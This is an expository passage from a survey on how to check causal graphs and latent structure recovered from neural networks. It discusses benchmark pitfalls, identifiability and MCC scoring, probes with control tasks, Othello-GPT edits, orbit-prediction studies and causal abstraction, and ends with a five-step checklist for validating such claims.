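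Rescaling doesn't remove all information about the causal order. In the example with w = 1.5, A accounts for 69% of the variance of B, and B accounts for 88% of the variance of C. These shares are the same in any units. Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023) used this pattern in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* to build a second trivial method. Since nobody knows a variable's causes in advance, the method sorts the variables by how well all the others together predict each one (its R²). In the three-variable example, it would correctly put A first but wrongly put C before B.

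The algorithm was tested on 1,000 simulated models, each with 20 variables and 40 arrows, and all rescaled. On one common type of random graph, it matched or beat the established algorithms only where the R² pattern was very strong. On scale-free graphs, where a few variables have many connections, it beat them except where the pattern was weakest.

They also used a real dataset on signalling proteins in cells, with 11 variables and a consensus graph of 17 arrows. The highest possible SID is 110.

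| Method | Average SID | Average SHD |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 43.7 | 11.4 |
| Sorting by variance | 45.1 | 15.5 |
| Sorting by R² | 48.1 | 14.4 |
| FGES | 48.4 | 12.8 |
| Random order | 52.6 | 16.2 |
| No arrows at all | 53 | 17 |

PC tests which variables are independent, and FGES searches for the graph with the best statistical score. The researchers assumed the correct direction wherever these algorithms left one open, which favored both. Even so, neither did particularly well, and PC's SID was less than 20% better than that of a graph with no arrows. One dataset can't show how well these methods work in general, and the consensus graph may itself contain errors. But the result is a reason not to expect scores on simulated data to carry over to real data.

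Attempts to repair the benchmarks have had mixed success. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) rescales variables during the simulation instead of afterwards, which removed the R² pattern in its tests. According to *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025), the pattern returns in reverse on denser graphs, where an algorithm could exploit it just as well by sorting in the opposite order. Kugler and colleagues add that the repair brings the simulated models closer to violating faithfulness. They suspect no benchmark can be neutral and cite evidence that such patterns may be real in some data, in which case using them would be reasonable.

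An experiment comparing FLOP with DirectLiNGAM shows how much the result depends on the choice of graphs. FLOP recovers only the equivalence class, while DirectLiNGAM uses non-Gaussian noise to find every direction. The data had 50 variables and 1,000 observations, and met DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. FLOP still did better on random graphs, because their equivalence classes are small and leave few directions to guess. On chains of 50 variables, where each class has 50 members, DirectLiNGAM did better because FLOP found the right connections but guessed their directions. A claim that one method recovers more accurate graphs therefore needs to specify the graphs, and should include the score of a trivial sorting method on the same data.

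### Reading a graph from a transformer

Supporters of causal-graph models often contrast them with ordinary networks, which have no visible graph. A paper from January 2026 challenges this contrast. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, trained ordinary transformers to forecast several related time series, then recovered a causal graph from them like this:

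1. The transformer learns to predict the next value of every series from recent values. With 10 series and a window of five time steps, there are 50 possible causes for each prediction.
2. The researchers trace each prediction back through the network to see how sensitive it is to each past value, using a refined form of gradient called layer-wise relevance propagation.
3. They average these sensitivities over the data and draw arrows from the few strongest inputs to each series.

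There is a proof that a past value is a direct cause exactly when the predicted distribution is sensitive to it. The proof assumes faithfulness, a long enough window, no effects within a single time step, and no hidden variables that create false links. Time order removes the problem of the chain and the fork, because an arrow can only point from the past to the future.

The researchers simulated data with up to a million time steps and compared the transformer with seven other methods. They measured success by F1, where a perfect score is 1, which combines the share of drawn arrows that are true with the share of true arrows found.

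| Simulated data | Transformer | Best rival | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 series | 0.95 | 0.98 (VAR-LiNGAM) | 0.05 |
| Linear, 100 series | 0.97 | 0.97 (VAR-LiNGAM) | 0.00 |
| Non-linear, 100 series | 0.58 | 0.18 (TCDF) | 0.00 |
| Non-linear, noise mixed with inputs | 0.58 | 0.62 (PCMCI) | 0.05 |
| Ten different linear graphs in turn | 0.25 | 0.19 (VAR-LiNGAM) | 0.06 |
| Ten hidden variables | 0.60 | 0.93 (DYNOTEARS) | 0.02 |

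The transformer was rarely far behind the best specialised method, and it led by a wide margin on big non-linear systems. But the comparison isn't matched, because only the transformer had prior information about the number of arrows. The simulator gave each series three causes on average, and the published counts fit a rule that always draws three arrows per series. The other methods ran with default settings, which didn't fix the number of arrows in advance. On the linear data with 10 series, PCMCI also found every true arrow, but it added almost as many false ones and scored only 0.69. It might have done much better with the same information.

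The same rule probably explains the poor result with hidden variables, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the transformer's inability to represent such variables. Hiding variables left only about 13 true arrows among the visible series. Because the rule draws 30 arrows, at most 44% of them can be correct, which is exactly the figure they report. The transformer also missed none of the true arrows. The experiment therefore can't show how much hidden variables harm the transformer's ranking of possible causes.

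Hidden variables are still a serious problem in principle. If people take umbrellas because they read the forecast, umbrellas in the morning will help predict rain in the afternoon. Unless the data include whatever the forecast was based on, a good predictor will be sensitive to the umbrellas, and its graph will have an arrow from umbrellas to rain.

To check the method, Wang and colleagues also shifted each input by one standard deviation and measured the average change in the transformer's predictions. The changes correlated strongly with the sensitivities, and more strongly on linear data. This test intervenes on the model's input, not on the simulated system, so it supports only the claim that the graph describes the transformer. The only evidence that the graph describes the system is the comparison with the known graph.

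The title also overstates the role of transformers. The proof covers any model that predicts well enough, and a simple convolutional network did about as well in many of the simulations. On data based on real medical records, a small two-layer network ranked a true arrow above a false one 87% of the time, compared with 72% for a simplified transformer. The small network also scored higher on air quality data (91% to 87%) but lower on traffic data (63% to 70%). Accurate prediction, together with time order and the other assumptions, makes it possible to recover the graph.

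Having a graph to show is therefore no longer much of an advantage for causal-graph models over ordinary networks, at least for time series. There is also no general reason to expect a built-in graph to represent the world more accurately than an extracted one, since both depend on similar assumptions. The built-in graph is a better description of its model, because a causal-graph model can't use an input that has no arrow. A transformer may still respond weakly to the 47 inputs left out by a rule that keeps three arrows, so someone who predicted its behaviour from the extracted graph could be wrong in ways the graph doesn't show.

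### Causal graphs over named concepts

Most inputs, such as photographs, aren't tables of meaningful variables. Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, therefore combine a causal graph with named concepts like those of a concept bottleneck model. The concepts in a plain bottleneck model all feed directly into the answer, but in a concept graph model one concept can also influence another, so the reader can follow intermediate steps.

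Dominici and colleagues report that these models generalise as well as networks without a visible causal structure. In their tests, correcting an intermediate step that the model got wrong made later steps more accurate and explanations of individual cases more reliable. The models also support "what if" questions about interventions and about how a case might have turned out differently, which the researchers propose as a way to check reliability and fairness.

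The improvement after corrections is good evidence that the later steps use the earlier ones. But as with "swelling" in the arthritis model, a correction can help even if the arrow doesn't match how the world works. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the cause in the real or simulated system and see whether the effect changes.

The same limit applies to fairness checks. Suppose a lender's model has an arrow from gender to occupation and another from occupation to the loan decision. Changing gender in the model then changes the decision through occupation. If the developer leaves out the first arrow, the same test shows no effect, even if women in the real world are refused more often because of the jobs open to them. Both results are correct for the graph being tested. Even a correct graph can have misleading labels because, as with any bottleneck model, a concept's score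 may carry information that its name doesn't cover.

### Whether people can use the graph

De Felice and colleagues define causal transparency by what a particular user can understand. By that definition, drawing the graph isn't enough to make a model transparent, and a claim of transparency needs a test on people. Recovery scores involve no readers, and correcting a concept shows what the model does with the right value but not whether a person would have noticed the mistake.

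An accurate diagram may not always help. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see a model's weights sometimes corrected its errors less than people who couldn't. Causal graphs also take some training to read. For example, the picture of a collider doesn't show that looking only at days with wet roads will make rain and street cleaning seem to prevent each other. With more variables, the reader also has to follow several paths at once, and some of their effects may cancel.

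A study of this would need to separate what people learn from the graph from what they already believe. Researchers could use unfamiliar variables, show some participants the true graph A → B → C and others the same graph with the first arrow reversed, and ask both groups all six questions about whether changing one variable affects another. A participant who read the faulty graph correctly and trusted it completely would get three answers wrong: the effects of A on B, A on C, and B on A. If both groups gave the same answers, the difference between the graphs would not have affected their reasoning.

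## Checking structure recovered from latent representations

The causal discovery methods in the previous section start from variables that someone has already measured. When the data are photographs or text, a model has to find the variables too. Researchers then claim that each number in the model's latent representation matches one real factor, so people can read its internal state directly. As with causal graphs, they usually check this on simulated data.

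### What the data can never settle

Imagine pictures of a disc in which only its position a and its brightness b vary. The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1. One model stores a and b. Another stores

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

which rotates the axes by 45 degrees. Rotating two independent Gaussians of equal variance gives two independent Gaussians, and u and v determine the picture just as fully as a and b do. Even an unlimited supply of pictures could not show which pair generated them.

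Identifiability describes which differences between two solutions the data can never rule out. Factors are identifiable up to a class of transformations if every solution that fits the data and meets the method's assumptions differs from the true factors only by a transformation in that class. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, describe three common classes:

- Reordering and rescaling: the model may store brightness before position, or in different units.
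- Reordering and bending: each variable may also be a smooth, reversible function of one factor, such as the cube of the position.
- Linear mixing: each variable may be a weighted sum of all the factors, as long as someone could reverse the mixing.

Each learned variable still has one meaning if the true variables have only been reordered, rescaled or bent. Linear mixing keeps all the information, but someone who looks at one learned variable at a time may find no meaning in any of them. A proof of identifiability that allows linear mixing therefore doesn't support a claim that single variables are readable.

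### Scoring a match

The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). The researcher correlates every learned variable with every true factor and ignores the signs, then pairs each factor with a different learned variable so that the total is as high as possible, and averages the paired correlations. Suppose these are the correlations:

| | Learned variable 1 | Learned variable 2 |
|---|---|---|
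| Position | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Brightness | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The model has recovered both factors in swapped order. Comparing them in the order given yields (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15, but the best matching yields (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85.

For the rotated solution, all four correlations are 1/√2 in absolute value, so the MCC is 0.71 however the researcher pairs the variables with the factors. That may look fairly good, although u and v each correlate equally strongly with both factors. Because a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2, a linear map still recovers both factors perfectly, with an R² of 1. R² is the right score for a claim that the information is easy to extract, but a claim that each variable has one meaning should be judged by the MCC.

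Correlation between factors in the data can also produce a high MCC. A model that stores 2a + b and a + 2b has an MCC of 0.89 if a and b are independent. If they have a correlation of 0.9, the same model scores 0.99, because a variable that tracks one factor now also tracks the other. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues prove that the MCC of a model whose variables mix the factors approaches 1 as the correlation between factors becomes extreme. They also show that a model that stores only one of ten factors still scores 1, because the MCC counts only matched pairs.

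Random numbers can also score well, because the matching picks the best of many chance correlations. In one test with half as many learned variables as samples, noise had an MCC of 0.83. The paper attributes this to the ratio of variables to samples, but its approximation for the score of noise, √(2 ln m / n) for m variables and n samples, depends mainly on the number of samples. For 4,096 variables and 400 samples, the approximation gives only about 0.2, even though the ratio is 20 times higher than in the test. Scoring noise of the same size as the real representation is safer than relying on a rule of thumb.

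*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), which tests interpretability methods on known concepts, avoids much of this inflation. It picks the best feature for each concept on one set of data, then measures the correlation on another set in which the concepts vary independently.

### Twelve thousand models and the effect of the seed

A representation is disentangled if changing one real factor changes only one learned variable. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that networks can't learn such representations from unlabelled data without further assumptions about the models and the data. For any set of independent factors, there are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new variable depends on every old one while the distribution of the data stays the same. The simplest case is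 a 45-degree rotation of two factors that follow the same bell curve, but the proof also covers factors with other distributions. A method that uses only the data can't distinguish the original factors from the mixed ones, so it must be wrong about at least one version.

The theorem does not settle whether the methods work in practice, since real data may have structure that suits them. Locatello and colleagues therefore trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images with known factors. They compared six methods, all based on the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few noisy numbers and reconstructs it from them. Each method adds a penalty meant to separate the factors. They tried six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds per strength. The seed determines the network's starting weights and other random choices in training.

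On average, the method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and the method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the seed. A good seed was often enough to lift a run with a bad setting above one with a good setting. The researchers conclude that seeds and settings matter more than the method. This is true of the two combined, which account for 63% of the variation, but the method explained more than the 22% that penalty strength added.

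A researcher who wants to keep only the best run needs the true factors to recognise it. Scores that require no labels, such as reconstruction error, didn't reliably identify good models. The settings that did best on one dataset and score matched or beat randomly chosen settings only 54.9% of the time on a different dataset and score. A well-disentangled model may therefore show only that someone trained many models and had the labels to choose among them. A larger follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reached the same conclusion with more than 14,000 models.

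Models with higher disentanglement scores also didn't reliably help another program learn from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues did not test the assumption that disentanglement makes a model interpretable, because they did not measure whether people understood the higher-scoring models more easily.

### An optical system with known factors

Causal representation learning avoids the impossibility result by using more information, such as data collected before and after someone changes one of the factors. It aims to recover the factors and the causal graph that links them. Most researchers test their methods on simulations that satisfy the methods' assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) instead tested three methods on a physical device.

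The device is a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other, and between them two rotating polarisers, filters whose relative angle determines how much light gets through. The researchers controlled five factors: the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two polarisers. They chose the causal links between these factors, so the experiment tests whether methods work on real images but not whether they work on causal links that occur naturally. They also built a noise-free simulator of the tunnel and ran each method on its output.

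Contrastive causal representation learning was applied to 60,000 images, 10,000 from normal operation and 10,000 from each of five interventions. On simulated images, its average MCC was 0.891, and it got two of the ten possible links in the graph wrong. On real images, the MCC fell to 0.285, it got an average of 7.6 links wrong, and five training runs produced very different graphs. Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to noise in the real images, which violates the method's assumption that the same factors always produce exactly the same image.

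A method that looks for what two sets of measurements have in common recovered the three colours from the camera and the light sensors. It failed to recover either polariser angle from the camera and an angle sensor, even though the sensor's reading was almost a perfect copy of the angle. A network of the same design could learn the angles from labelled images, so the images did contain them. The method may have missed them because the overall brightness of an image depends only on the difference between the two angles, and the individual angles show up mainly in reflections around the edge.

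The last method, CITRIS, uses sequences of images and a record of which factor changed at each step. It failed on both real and simulated data, with an average R² of about 0.1 between its variables and the factors they should match. The researchers left out a step of the original procedure that uses the true factors to choose among models, because a user wouldn't have those factors.

These failures might have other causes, such as an unsuitable network design. Gamella and colleagues searched many settings, reproduced earlier synthetic results to check their code, and got help from the creators of two of the methods. They still can't rule out other causes for the two methods that also struggled on simulated data. They corrected some statements about the device and one of the scores after discussions with Locatello and others. The drop from 0.891 to 0.285 is the clearest result, because the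 method, the factors and the number of images stayed the same.

### Probes and control tasks

Other researchers use probes to look for real factors in networks trained only to predict. Even when a powerful probe predicts a factor well, it may be computing most of that factor itself rather than reading it from the network's representations.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo, an early language network. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be labelled an adverb. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can succeed only by memorising the label for each word. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy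 on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The linear probe and the neural network probe were about equally accurate, but the network could memorise almost any labels, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer may have scored higher only because words are easier to recognise there. Comparing two models by probe accuracy could mislead researchers in the same way.

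Selectivity also has a weakness, because activations that preserve each word's identity make the control task easier for any probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on the control task's random labels. That score would have made it the least selective probe in the study, although another test in the study had pointed to the opposite conclusion.

A control probe must be able to use the same shortcut as the real probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would restore a correct answer when copied into another run. Early activations restored the correct answer more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The study shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the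 shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) examined whether a network trained on lists of moves memorises surface patterns or builds a model of the game. The network, Othello-GPT, is a transformer with 25 million parameters. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), more than 99% of the moves it predicts are legal, although its training data included neither the rules nor the board.

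Probes recovered the state of the board from the activations with few errors. These were non-linear probes, however, and the moves so far completely determine the board. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the probe could have worked out the board itself. An intervention gives better evidence:

1. The network reads a list of moves, and the probe reads the board from its activations.
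2. The researchers choose a square and decide to change the disc on it.
3. They alter the activations until the probe reads the edited board. The list of moves stays the same.
4. They check whether the network now predicts moves that are legal on the edited board.

The network's predictions followed the edit, which we would not expect if the network had ignored the information the probe was reading. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls a result of this kind strong evidence that the network computes and uses a stand-in for the board.

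Linear probes had initially failed to recover the Othello board from the model's activations. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) shows that they succeed when the labels "black" and "white" are replaced with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" refers to the player about to move. Suppose a disc is coded as +1 if it is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and the turn is coded as +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The product of the two numbers is then +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. A linear probe can add these numbers but not multiply them together, so it can read "mine" directly and still fail on "black". A failed probe may therefore mean that the model represents the information in a different form from the one the researcher chose for the labels.

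Nanda and Lee could also change a square on the board by adding a multiple of the probe's direction for the new state to the activations. Editing a single layer has some effect, but editing several works better, according to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), probably because several layers both build the board and use it.

A successful edit doesn't prove that the network uses the probe's direction. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied networks trained on more than one version of the game. Probes fitted to one version could edit boards in another almost as well as the probes fitted to that version, even where the two sets of directions were only moderately similar. The edits are good evidence that the network uses information about the board, but weaker evidence of how it stores that information.

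### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network might use the board to choose moves but not for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by giving trained networks new tasks to measure their inductive bias, the tendency to generalise in a particular way from little data. If a network has learned to represent a game as a sequence of boards, it should treat two lists of moves alike when they lead to the same board, even on an unfamiliar task.

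In one test, researchers assigned a random 0 or 1 to each Othello board, trained the network further on a few examples, and looked at its answers for other games, repeating this with many random assignments. One score measures whether the network gives the same answer for the same board, and the other measures whether it tends to give different answers for different boards. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer already trained on Othello moves scored 0.70 on the first and 0.62 on the second. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the transformer rely more on the board.

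Different boards can allow the same legal moves, and the trained networks tended to treat such boards alike. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the whole board, many of the incorrect boards they produced still had the right set of legal moves. This is compatible with the edits to Othello-GPT, which researchers judged by their effect on legal moves. These networks may also differ from Othello-GPT, since they predicted a legal move only about 90% of the time.

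The best-known experiment in the paper concerns planets. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned from 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further to predict this force, but its predictions were poor. They then used symbolic regression to find a formula for the network's force predictions on five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas. According to one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

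This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't imply a reusable model of the physics. But further training changes the network, and a network could contain the force in a form that this training fails to use.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way Vafa's network received its data. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins and had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. In the released network, a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, too imprecise to calculate distances well. Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on exact coordinates, adding some noise to make the models robust, and varied how many past positions each model received as input.

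| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given two of the planet's positions, the network's activations matched Newton's account, in which a force changes the planet's motion. Given 100, they matched Kepler's older account, in which planets follow ellipses, and the network's predictions were more accurate. Both accounts are true of these orbits, so a test for one true structure can fail because the network has learned another.

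Liu and colleagues used an easier problem, with a single planet and a sun of fixed strength. The force then depends only on the planet's current position, so a probe might find it in a network that doesn't calculate forces. They report the best layer for each quantity. Because they did not edit the activations, their results show what a linear probe can read, not what the network uses. Probing an untrained network of the same size would show how much of the 0.999 came from training. Running Vafa's test on the new networks would show whether encoding the force helps them with new tasks.

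### Mapping any network to any algorithm

Researchers sometimes claim not only that a network represents one variable, but that it carries out a particular algorithm step by step. Causal abstraction makes this claim precise. The researcher maps each variable in the algorithm to part of the network's activations, runs the network on two inputs, and copies the activations for one variable from one run into the other. The researcher then checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of outputs that match the prediction is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

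*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without limits on the mapping, this test can be passed for any algorithm and almost any network. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network solves the task and that no layer loses information about the input. A flexible enough mapping can then identify the whole input from the activations, work out what the algorithm would do, and choose new activations that make the network produce that answer. This means the mapping itself can compute the algorithm, just as a powerful probe could compute the Othello board.

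Their experiments show that ordinary training can find such mappings. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm they tested for first determines the order in which the names appear, then picks the right one. With a non-linear mapping, Pythia models with random weights matched this algorithm perfectly, although they couldn't do the task. With a linear mapping, the match came close to perfect only after the model was trained, and it improved roughly as the model did.

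The proof doesn't show that such a mapping will work on new inputs, and some mappings failed in practice. On a task of judging whether pairs of inputs were equal, no mapping got much above 50% for an algorithm that simply stores the first input. Testing on new inputs is therefore useful, but not enough, because the mappings for random networks did well on examples kept out of their training.

Allowing only linear mappings prevents the trivial result but assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that don't, but says nobody had yet found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. A linear mapping is therefore a reasonable default for language models, as long as researchers report how the same kind of mapping scores on a network with random weights. Comparisons between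 models need particular care because a more flexible mapping can make either one look more orderly.

### A necessary and readable part that fails its role

Researchers can misidentify the role of part of a network even when they use simple probes and edits. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks that included arithmetic, comparisons, and calculations with dates and times.

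In one case, Quirke removed five attention heads from a Qwen model that was adding and subtracting clock times. The probability of the right answer fell by a factor of about 6.5, compared with at most 1.6 on any other kind of task. Probes could read information about the task from the selected heads. Restoring the most important head's normal activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Many researchers would conclude that this head signals which operation the model should perform.

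If the attention head carried an instruction to add, copying its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. This copy made the addition answer about 3.4 times as likely, but a control copy from another subtraction prompt made it about 3.8 times as likely. The head therefore carried something general about the prompt rather than an instruction to add.

None of the heads tested in this way passed. The full test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task, and most of these results have no confidence intervals. Quirke also checked whether the method can detect a transferable instruction. A known instruction raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. Some heads might therefore carry an instruction that the test can't reveal. Still, the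 result shows that removing, reading and restoring a part can all succeed without establishing what the part does.

### An order for the checks

These experiments suggest checking recovered structure in five steps, from the cheapest and weakest evidence to the strongest:

1. **Decodable.** A simple probe or matching score finds the factor on data that played no part in fitting it. The researcher says in advance which transformations count as a match.
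2. **Better than control.** The score clearly beats the same procedure on random labels, on noise of the same size and on an untrained network. For Othello, the untrained network is essential, because the list of moves already determines the board.
3. **Stable across seeds.** Networks trained from different starting points give similar scores, and the researcher reports all of them. Agreement alone is not enough, since every run could recover the same mixture of two factors.
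4. **Used by the model.** Editing the factor changes the output in the predicted direction, and by more than an equally large edit that should have no such effect. Quirke's time-arithmetic head fails here despite its large effect on the answer.
5. **Predictive on new inputs.** The recovered structure correctly predicts what the model will do in situations that the researcher did not use to find it, including its mistakes. If a network tracks only enough of the Othello board to find legal moves, for example, it should confuse boards that allow the same moves when it learns a new task, as Vafa's networks tended to do.
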